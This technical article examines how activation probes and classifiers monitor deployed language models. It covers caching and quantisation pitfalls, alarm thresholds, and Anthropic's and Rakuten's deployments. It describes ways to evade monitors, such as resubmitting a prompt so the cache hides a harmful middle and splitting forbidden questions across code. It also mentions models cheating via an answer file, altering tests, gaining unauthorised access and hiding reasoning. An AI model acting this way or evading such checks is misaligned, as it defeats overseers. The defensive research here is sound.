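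The test conditions were fairly mild. Busy servers run batches much larger than 16, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they have to work at low false positive rates on harder cases. One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely because the model produced values too large for the format, which turned most of its hidden states into "not a number". Comparing such a value with any threshold returns false, so a simple alarm rule would never fire. The model's answers would also be useless, so somebody would probably notice.

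### Cached tokens without hidden states

The engine computes no hidden states for cached tokens, so a probe cannot read the retailer's 640 tokens of standing instructions at the start of the customer's first prompt. It can read only the remaining 68% of that prompt. If the customer then asks a 50-token follow-up question, the engine may reuse nearly all of the first 2,200 tokens, leaving about 2% of the conversation for the probe to read.

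An operator can have this problem without having turned on prefix caching. According to Modular, which makes serving software, vLLM and SGLang usually enable it by default. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the technique "almost a free lunch" and notes that many public services use it. A user of vLLM-Omni, an extension of vLLM for models that also handle sound and images, documented the effect in a feature request, *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O (Multi-round / Service Scenarios)* (2026). For the second of two similar prompts, the software returned 57 hidden states with caching off and 25 with caching on.

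*ProbeX*, a public code repository, gives the only figures here for a monitoring workload. They are one developer's measurements, and nobody appears to have reviewed them. On requests that shared a long opening, monitors of interior tokens (all those before the last) could not read 94.4% of the workload. The throughput penalty for forcing the engine to recompute the cached tokens was about 2.2×, which presumably means the server handled less than half as many requests. Both numbers depend heavily on how much text the requests share. For the customer's first question, recomputation would add 640 tokens to the 1,360 that the engine processes anyway, or 47% more prefill.

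The engine computed hidden states for the cached tokens when it first processed them, and a probe could have scored them then. The problem arises when the system doesn't save the result. Suppose a prompt has a harmful request in the middle, and a probe that averages over tokens blocks it. If the sender resubmits the prompt, the engine may find almost all of it in the cache. The probe would then average only the last few tokens, and the prompt could pass.

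There are several ways to close the gap:

| Fix | What the probe can use | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the last token | One hidden state | None | Can miss evidence earlier in the prompt |
| Recompute cached tokens | Every hidden state | Throughput | Gives up the benefit of caching |
| Store hidden states with the cache | Hidden states still in the store | Memory and transfers | The store may discard them |
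| Store scores with the cache | A running score | A few bytes | A new probe needs new scores |

A last-token probe still works with caching because the engine must reprocess the last prompt token to predict the next one. In *ProbeX*, that token's hidden state was almost identical with and without caching (cosine similarity 0.99997). But last-token probes were the weakest of the six types that McKenzie and colleagues tried. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) found that these probes often missed jailbreaks that they detected when applied to earlier tokens. However, acting on the highest score at any token also flagged every harmless test prompt.

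Two systems already store hidden states with the cache, for speech models in which a second model needs the first one's hidden states. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* describes a table in CPU memory with one row for every token position in the KV cache. When the engine finds a cached block, it looks up the same rows and joins them to the newly computed hidden states. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes the other system, which deletes a block's hidden states when their keys and values are gone but may also delete them earlier to save memory. In that case it returns only the unbroken part at the start, so a monitor has to check how many tokens it received. vLLM's extraction feature also works with caching, but according to vLLM it saves only the prompt's hidden states, so it can't be used to check answers.

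Storing scores takes far less space than storing hidden states. For a 16-token block on Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's hidden states take 262 KB, while Kramár and colleagues' running average takes 8 bytes per attention head. A rolling mean also needs the values of the last nine tokens, since the next window may start in the cached text.

Each stored score needs a label that covers the whole prefix, as vLLM's cache labels do, because a token's hidden state depends on all the text before it. The label must also identify the model, its settings and the version of the probe. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) shows that a cache shared between servers can return data that one server computed correctly but under a different configuration. Old cache entries can also affect the model's behaviour. In tests reported in *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), habits that one model had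 learned in fine-tuning moved to another along with the first model's keys and values. A company that changes its model should therefore clear the KV cache and the stored scores together.

### Draft tokens that never reach the user

Many servers use speculative decoding to produce tokens faster. A small draft model, or an extra layer attached to the main model, proposes the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. That pass also computes hidden states for the rejected tokens. As *Make Every Draft Count* (2026) explains, one wrong token invalidates every hidden state after it.

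Suppose the draft model proposes "section 7.4", but the main model rejects it and writes that the warranty doesn't mention hard water. A probe that scores every row of the pass would raise an alarm about a clause the customer never sees. The monitoring tool must add a token's score to a running total only after the engine accepts that token.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, follow this rule and also turn the draft layer into a classifier. After the accepted text, they add one to five learned vectors in place of words, and a linear classifier reads the draft layer's last output. On three Qwen models, the classifier detected user instructions that contradicted the operator's with 88–92% accuracy, compared with 91–94% for a MultiMax probe. The added vectors get information about earlier text from the draft layer's stored keys and values, so the method might still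 work with a cached prefix if the engine caches the draft layer's data too. An operator would have to test that.

Speculative decoding could also change the model's answers. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested this in vLLM with Llama and Qwen models, including runs with deliberately harmful draft models, and found no difference in the safety of the outputs. The models always chose the most likely token in these tests, whereas most services sample tokens. Still, the main risk seems to be that a probe will score the wrong tokens.

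### Quantised and fine-tuned models

Quantisation stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits to save memory and time. It tries to keep the model's behaviour the same, whereas fine-tuning sets out to change it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared their effects on linear probes for two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes for four properties at six layers, froze them and ran them on up to 12 altered versions of each model. Combined with five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons:

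| Change to the model | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the model's weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (LoRA trained on a quantised model) | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's claim that QLoRA is especially damaging rests on an uneven comparison. The QLoRA row covers one adapter, trained on safety examples, while each LoRA row averages three adapters trained for different purposes.

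How well a probe held up depended as much on the property it detects as on the method. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal data, but in only 8% for probes that distinguish requests the model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained to rewrite text without personal data, which may explain part of the difference. In *ProbeX*, the privacy probe was also the most fragile. Four common ways to quantise the weights or the KV cache left that paper's probes intact, and only a crude four-bit method damaged one.

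Detection at the thresholds operators use fell more than the small changes in AUROC suggested. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the median share caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For high-stakes requests, the falls were 0.014 and 12 percentage points. The detection figures are rough, because each test had at most about 150 harmless examples, and a 1% rate allows only one false alarm among them. A live probe also keeps its old threshold, so if fine-tuning shifts all the scores upwards, the number of false alarms will rise.

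The information usually remains in the hidden states after fine-tuning. New probes that Duan trained on the altered models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Suppose a probe reads the first number of a hidden state and raises an alarm if that number is above 3. A harmful request with the hidden state (4, 0) triggers the alarm. If fine-tuning rotates all hidden states by 60 degrees, that request's hidden state becomes about (2, 3.5) and no longer triggers the alarm, although harmful and harmless requests are as far apart as before.

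This suggests a way to repair probes without retraining them. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applied it before the frozen probe. In a separate test, this fixed all 111 probes that needed repair. The standard for success was low, since a probe counted as fixed if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, but the privacy probes returned to almost exactly their original AUROC. To use this repair, a company has to keep the old model long enough to run the texts through it.

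In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) run a fixed set of several hundred texts, called anchors, through the model. For each new request, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and compute its angle to each anchor's vector. The probe's only inputs are these angles. If fine-tuning rotates every hidden state in the same way, the angles stay the same, and a model of a different size still produces one angle per anchor. After a change of model, the operator only has to process the anchors again, rather than fit a map between the models.

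Bakker and Louizos report that these probes hold up better than standard ones after updates. When they moved a probe to an entirely different model, it kept on average at least 85% of its AUROC above chance, so a probe at 0.90 would typically stay at 0.84 or higher. But results varied by task, and on one set of trivia questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The method also takes more memory than a linear probe. On the 70-billion-parameter model, 300 anchors would need about 0.4 GB, and comparing one token with all of them would add 0.3% to the forward pass.

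### False alarms at ten million requests a day

Even a probe that works exactly as tested can be impractical when harmful requests are very rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, compared with nearly half for the retailer, where problem cases were 100 times as common. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 42 people working eight-hour days.

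For half of its alarms to be correct, the larger service would need a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, or nine in a million. No test described so far is large enough to measure a rate that low. The number of examples needed follows from a short calculation that Gao uses to set alarm thresholds. If a probe's true false positive rate is α, the probability that it flags none of m independent harmless examples is (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than α, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

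m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| Limit on the false positive rate | Harmless examples needed if none is flagged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0009% | about 333,000 |

With the minimum number of examples, the threshold must equal the highest harmless score, and a single outlier can push it above the scores of most harmful requests. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. For a 5% limit, Gao's procedure uses the second-highest score with 100 harmless examples and the 12th-highest with 372. If no score satisfies the limit, the procedure sets no threshold.

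In a test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of agents that operate a web browser, the probe abstained despite a respectable AUROC of 0.874. Only 23 independent harmless tasks were available for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% false positive limit. A probe that abstains raises no false alarms, but Gao warns against reporting this as a false positive rate of zero.

A second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection through the results of an agent's tool calls. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the injected instructions. The 100 harmless cases were enough for Gao to set a threshold for a 10% limit on false alarms. But on new tasks, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. The probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.2% if the new tasks had come from the same population as the old ones. At the 5% limit, the probe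 raised no false alarms but caught only two of 38 successful attacks.

The limits did hold in two simpler tests, on high-stakes requests and on predicting refusals. At the 5% limit, the probes raised false alarms in 1.0% and 1.8% of harmless cases, and caught 50% and 72% of the cases they were meant to detect. So the calculation is sound, but it does not predict how many harmful cases a probe will catch, and its guarantee holds only for traffic like the sample.

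Repeated checks on one task raise the chance of a false alarm. Gao counted a harmless AgentDojo case as a false alarm if the probe flagged any of its harmless attempts (up to ten per case). If errors are independent, a 5% false positive rate per attempt gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts, and a 0.1% rate per step gives an 18% chance over an agent's 200 steps. An operator who pays for reviews per task should therefore limit the false positive rate per task and count ten attempts at the same task as one example.

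Live traffic can supply the harmless examples. The larger service receives 3,000 requests in 26 seconds, though a random sample from several weeks and many users would be more representative. Reviewers don't have to label every request in a sample of 3,000. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the sample has a 3% chance of containing one, and that request could only raise the threshold, which would reduce detection without adding false alarms. The 0.0009% limit, however, requires a sample of 333,000, which would contain about three harmful requests, probably with some of the highest scores. Reviewers would have to find and remove them before setting the threshold.

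### What to test after each change

The most useful preparation is to save a fixed set of harmful and harmless conversations as exact tokens, with their old scores. Before a change goes live, the operator can run the set through the old and new servers and compare the results.

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New GPU, kernel, batch size or number format | Compare verdicts on the stored conversations one by one, and check for values that aren't numbers |
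| Prefix caching or a shared cache | Send each prompt twice and check that the second score matches the first |
| Speculative decoding | Check that the scored tokens are exactly those the user received |
| Quantisation | Spot-check detection and false alarms at the live threshold |
| Fine-tuning or a new model | Clear the caches, run the full labelled set, then realign or retrain the probe if needed |
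| New standing instructions, tools or users | Set the threshold again on a new sample of harmless traffic |

Any repair to a probe changes its scores, so the probe also needs a new threshold. A company with dozens of probes may not have time to test them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. When there was time to test 30% of the probes, the model's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the damaged ones than simpler methods. Duan recommends using it only to decide which probes to test first.

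## What companies report from live deployments

Companies can use live traffic to measure how often a check fires and how much computation it uses. They learn much less about the problems it misses, because nobody has labelled the requests. They also choose which figures to publish, and outsiders can rarely verify them. Google uses misuse probes in Gemini, and both Anthropic and Rakuten have described checks on model internals that they tested on real traffic.

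### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as the model produced it. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this design increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

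Attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. They could split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the prompt looked like ordinary code. They could also tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. These tricks made the model less capable, to different degrees. On a set of difficult science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

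Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. To save computation, they put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one, then replaced the smaller one with a probe. They paid outside testers to attack each version with eight weapons-related questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

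| System | Computation (original design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

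In the final system, the probe scores every exchange during generation. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then combines the two scores, expressed as logits:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe's score is 3 and the system refuses when z is above 0. If the classifier's score is −2, z is 0.75 and the system refuses. If the classifier's score is −4, meaning the exchange is more likely to be harmless, z is −0.15 and the answer continues. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade for Gemini, the larger model's result replaces the probe's. Anthropic's researchers instead combined the probe's and classifier's scores because together they caught more attacks than either did alone. The probe's scores also agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than another external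 classifier's scores did, which suggests that the probe picks up different signals.

### Training a probe to score unfinished answers

Each training exchange has one label, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is complete. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and the user goes on to ask about a weapon in only one of them. Ordinary training would treat the shared opening as harmful in that conversation and harmless in the other, and push the probe's predicted probability of harm for the opening towards 50%.

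Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each position t:

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the average score over the latest 16 tokens, the sum covers all scored positions s, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. They set τ to 1. If three positions in a harmful conversation score −3, −3 and 4, the last receives 99.8% of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the position that looks most harmful, which discourages false alarms.

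Averaging over 16 tokens limits the effect of any single odd token on the probe's score, as the rolling means do in Kramár and colleagues' probes. In live serving, the probe instead uses an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number per request.

The probe reads the hidden states of all the model's layers, joined into one vector. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, it missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, and every version that read fewer layers did worse. The probe adds very little computation, but the serving engine has to give it access to every layer's hidden states. Used alone, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a chemistry student's questions would probably reach the second stage more often than most users' questions.

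### A month of Claude traffic

The production figures for the final system come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system scores real traffic but its verdicts normally don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The combined score would have led to refusals in 0.05% of all exchanges, so the second stage cleared about 99% of those it received.

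The reported saving in computation is consistent with the escalation rate. In the version with two external classifiers, the second stage processed around 10% of traffic and accounted for about 23% of the total computation of 27.8, or 6.4. Running it on all traffic would therefore take about 64. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, it would take 3.5, which matches the table. Nearly all of the remaining computation comes from escalated exchanges, so if a change in traffic doubled the escalation rate, the computation would roughly double too.

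Cunningham and colleagues calculate their headline 40-fold saving by comparing the final system with their own exchange classifier. The saving is about 29-fold compared with the original design. If the original design still added 23% to the cost of serving the model, the final system would add about 0.8%.

The probe reduced computation, but other changes account for most of the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but their own newer implementation of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

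The 0.05% includes any real attacks the system caught, so it is an upper limit on the false positive rate rather than the rate itself. That limit is impressively low for a check on live traffic. But if only 100 of the 10 million daily exchanges were harmful, at least 98% of the 5,000 refusals would still be mistakes.

The attack tests don't clearly separate the last three systems in the table. At the rate found for the two external classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with nearly a 50% chance of finding no more than one. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between rounds. The results support the claim that the probe saved computation without an obvious loss of protection, but there are too few of them to show that the final system is the most robust. Expert testers outside the payment programme found universal jailbreaks for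 the version with two external classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A flag during streaming blocks the rest of the answer. The paper's main text reports the saving in computation but gives no figure for added delay. It also doesn't state whether the answer pauses while the Haiku classifier reads the exchange, or how many flagged exchanges reviewers judged to be real attacks. In the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth (2026) reports that Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

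### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's agents

Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of Japanese and English messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the two companies built a check to find this information and states that Rakuten deployed it.

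The probes read the internals of a sidecar, a smaller model that processes the same messages in parallel with the model that answers the user. The sidecar here is Llama 3.1 8B. A company that rents its main model through another firm's interface could use the same arrangement, because it needs access only to the sidecar's internals. But this requires running a second model, whereas Anthropic's probe reuses hidden states that Claude has already computed.

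The system splits each message into overlapping sections of up to 128 tokens and runs them through the sidecar. An SAE encoder turns each token's hidden state at layer 12 into 32,768 features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then assigns the token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none. The sidecar model has 32 layers, so an operator who copied this design could stop it after layer 12 and avoid more than half of its computation.

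A sidecar that runs in parallel with the main model adds little delay, but if the filter has to remove an address before the main model reads it, the main model has to wait. Goodfire describes both a parallel sidecar and filtering before further processing, so the order is somewhat unclear.

To protect customers' privacy, the researchers trained the probes only on synthetic messages. They then tested them on production data from Rakuten, which varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data. They mainly compared recall, the share of personal details that each method found, because a missed detail is worse than a false alarm in this setting. The SAE probes did better than probes on raw hidden states, including attention probes, and their performance dropped much less from synthetic to real messages.

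DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same task, matched the SAE probes when a method had to mark the exact beginning and end of each personal detail, and beat them when marking half of the detail's tokens was enough. The second measure is important for privacy because a detail that fails it has gone mostly unnoticed. DeBERTa is also considerably smaller than the sidecar. Rakuten's results therefore don't show that the company needed to read internals to detect personal data.

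Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend than fine-tuned models. A company that already runs a sidecar can add another probe with little extra computation and without changing the existing ones, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training, which might damage what it already does well. This argument is reasonable for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but weaker for one that only wants to find phone numbers.

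Reading the sidecar's internals worked much better than asking it for an answer. When prompted to find personal data, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. Prompting larger models worked about as well as the probe, but Goodfire calculates that GPT-5 Mini would cost 10 times as much as the probe and Claude Opus 4.1 500 times as much.

The test on real messages came before the decision to deploy. Goodfire's account gives no figures from after that decision, such as how many messages were checked or how many personal details the probes missed. The claim that the project is the first known enterprise use of SAEs for guardrails is Goodfire's own.

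### Why the SAE probes transferred better

The Rakuten result surprised the researchers, because raw hidden states had done better in most controlled comparisons. Goodfire cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that SAE features usually gave no advantage, and two other studies, one from Google DeepMind, in which SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind recall predicting that sparse SAE probes would generalise better to new kinds of data, which "by and large seems to have been false".

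Their prediction was plausible. If every address in the synthetic messages is on its own line, a probe trained on 4,096 raw numbers may learn to recognise that layout and miss an address in the middle of a customer's complaint. If the SAE has a feature for postal addresses in any layout, a classifier built on that feature should still work. But the SAE may not have learned such a feature, and it always loses some of the information in the hidden state.

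Goodfire offers four possible reasons for the different result:

| Possible reason | Rakuten test | Earlier comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Change between training and test data | Synthetic to real messages | Probably smaller |
| SAE size | 8 features per number in the hidden state | Mostly 32 |
| Task | Classify each token | Classify a whole prompt |
| Language | Japanese and English | English |

SAE size could matter because larger SAEs tend to split one concept into several narrower features. For example, a large SAE might have separate features for addresses in Tokyo and Osaka, while a smaller one might have a single feature for both. If the synthetic messages mention only Tokyo, a classifier trained on them would not learn to use the large SAE's Osaka feature.

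On data like the training set, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone. This suggests that language matters, but it may not be the only cause, because the comparison used different SAEs and the Japanese test also used a different version of Llama. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese, and the SAE's training data included Japanese web pages, which may have helped the SAE find useful features that a classifier couldn't learn from a few synthetic examples. The SAE probes also held up better when the researchers deliberately mislabelled part of the training data.

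None of these tests isolates the cause of the advantage on real messages. To do that, the researchers would have to change one factor at a time, for example by testing SAEs of several sizes on the same Rakuten data. Tillman and Mossing also found an advantage for SAE features, and their results suggest another factor, the way a method combines tokens. Without settling the dispute, developers can train both kinds of probe and compare them on a few hundred labelled messages from their own service. Both probes can use the same forward pass, so the second adds little computation.

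### Choosing a threshold for a very large model

Baseten, which hosts open models for other businesses, serves Kimi K3, one of the largest. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens of context, according to Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*. Running a second model of similar size would be very expensive, so a host at this scale has a strong reason to reuse the model's own hidden states.

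In a hypothetical example, such a host can pay $200 per million exchanges to run a monitor, or $200,000 per million to have a large model grade every exchange. At one threshold, the monitor catches 94% of problem cases with a false positive rate of 9%. A stricter threshold lowers those figures to 93% and 5%.

If 1,000 of a million exchanges were problems, the first threshold would catch ten more of them than the stricter one but raise about 40,000 more false alarms. Grading those would cost $8,000, or $800 for each additional problem caught. Even at the stricter threshold, the monitor would wrongly flag about 50,000 exchanges, and grading them would cost $10,000, or 50 times as much as the monitor. The whole cascade would still cost about a twentieth as much as grading every exchange.

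### When written reasoning reveals less

Anthropic's and Rakuten's checks look for content that is present in the text, such as instructions for a weapon or a customer's phone number. A good enough grader could find this content without access to the model's internals, so a probe's main advantage is lower cost. Laboratories also want internal monitors for problems that don't show up in the text.

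*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now does more work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. One reason for the shift is that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models become more capable. Another is the growing need to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved.

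Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A coding agent might, for example, plan to alter a test so that its faulty program passes. A grader can catch the plan before the edit if the agent has to write it down, but otherwise the grader sees only the edit, which may look like routine maintenance.

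The Mythos finding concerns what the model can do, so it doesn't establish how often the model leaves out important reasoning in normal use. Probes also don't become more accurate when a model's written reasoning becomes less informative. Developers need labelled examples to train and test a probe, but people and language models usually assign those labels by reading text. Developers would have to get examples of unwritten plans another way, such as by deliberately training a model to misbehave, and that model may differ internally from one that misbehaves without such training.

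Anthropic's low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a probe could detect hidden intentions. Lindsey says that techniques for reading activations still need to be improved, evaluated and deployed. The update supports the case for such monitors but includes no results from a deployed one.

### Research plans and work on training

Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier. On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with a proxy task, a test with a clear result that should indicate progress on the larger problem.

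Nanda and colleagues made the change partly because of their experience with SAEs. They worked on SAEs for much of 2024 and got them to reconstruct hidden states more accurately with few active features. They now think they would have learned much more from practical tasks such as classification, because they couldn't judge what an SAE was good for from its reconstruction score. They still find SAEs useful for discovering things that researchers weren't looking for. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought, and developing complex ones only when those fail.

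This advice fits the deployed systems fairly well, since Anthropic uses a linear probe and Rakuten could have used a fine-tuned classifier. But the DeepMind statement is about research methods and doesn't announce a monitoring product. The statement's main example is an audit in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, when no users were waiting for an answer.

Goodfire's work with OpenAI also takes place away from live traffic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

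On 5 November, Goodfire presented a way to use probes during training. Booth describes an experiment in which models had to solve mathematics puzzles with access to an answer file they were told not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise this cheating and says the technique sharply reduces it, though it has tested only models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest current systems. After such training, the same probe isn't a reliable monitor, because the model may have learned to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

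## Case studies of debugging with model internals

The deployed checks at Anthropic and Rakuten return only a score or a label. To find out why a model misbehaved, an engineer has to investigate afterwards, and can then use tools that need too much computation to run on all traffic. Most of the published evidence on such investigations comes from case studies, in which researchers describe how they traced one behaviour. A good case study can establish a plausible cause for one event, but it can't show how often the method works, because nobody counts the investigations that failed.

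### Saving and replaying a flagged request

Suppose a probe flags the invented section 7.4. The engineer can investigate only if the server has saved enough to run the request again:

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact tokens of the prompt, tool results and answer | The same text can correspond to different tokens |
| Model version, including adapters and quantisation | Each version produces different hidden states |
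| Sampling settings and random seed | They affect which tokens the engine draws |
| Engine version, GPU type and number format | They affect rounding |
| Active steering vectors and their strengths | Steering changes the hidden states |
| Probe scores for each token | They show the engineer where to look |

This takes up only a few kilobytes per request, but the operator also has to keep the old model's weights.

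The engineer can then replay the request in two ways. They can run the stored prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, which recovers nearly the same hidden states as before. Or they can resample, which means cutting the record at a chosen point and having the model generate a new continuation, usually many times. The engineer can also edit the record before replaying it to test what the behaviour depends on.

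A resampled answer may differ from the original because of random sampling, rounding or a tool that now returns something else. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. One model stopped after recognising the name of a real company. When the researchers resampled from that point, it stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of runs. A single replay would probably have shown the model continuing. At that rate, it takes 53 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it stop within ten actions at least once.

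Server settings can also affect whether a behavior is reproducible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. The model usually gave an even number, but this depended on small details of the prompt and on rounding. The researchers couldn't reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

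Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on a changing world. For longer replays, Anthropic had a Claude model invent the tools' responses, but the company warns that this may make the tested model behave unnaturally.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a hidden state in a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Training works like this:

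1. The researchers run ordinary text through the original model and record hidden states from one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the model.
2. They insert a hidden state h into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation. It has just the layers up to the one under study, and a learned linear map turns its last hidden state into ĥ, an estimate of h.
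4. The researchers compute the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². They train the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour explanations that lead to small errors.

For the hidden state just before "7.4", the verbalizer might write "formal text, about to cite a clause number" on one attempt and "friendly travel advice" on another. If their errors are 0.15 and 0.45, training makes explanations like the first more likely, without anyone having to label either one as right or wrong.

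Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average error divided by the variance of the hidden states. For example, an average error of 0.15 and a variance of 0.5 give a fraction of 0.7. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given a hidden state in place of a word, so the researchers first train both halves on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. This gives a reconstruction score of 0.3–0.4. It also helps keep the explanations readable. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled even as the score rose.

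The verbalizer would have to write about 100,000 tokens to explain all 200 tokens of the warranty answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. An engineer would therefore use probe scores or a grader to choose which tokens to explain.

A company may not need a new NLA each time it fine-tunes its model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models and found a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model. They also put into words the difference between the hidden states of a fine-tuned model and its original. This revealed the secret word for most models trained to conceal one. An engineer could try the same comparison when a model starts misbehaving after fine-tuning.

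### Findings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian well before the model answered in Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four other transcripts, each involving a different language, they also found references to that language before the model answered in it.

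This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found some. This case is the most convincing because the final evidence doesn't depend on the NLA. A stricter test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the behaviour stops.

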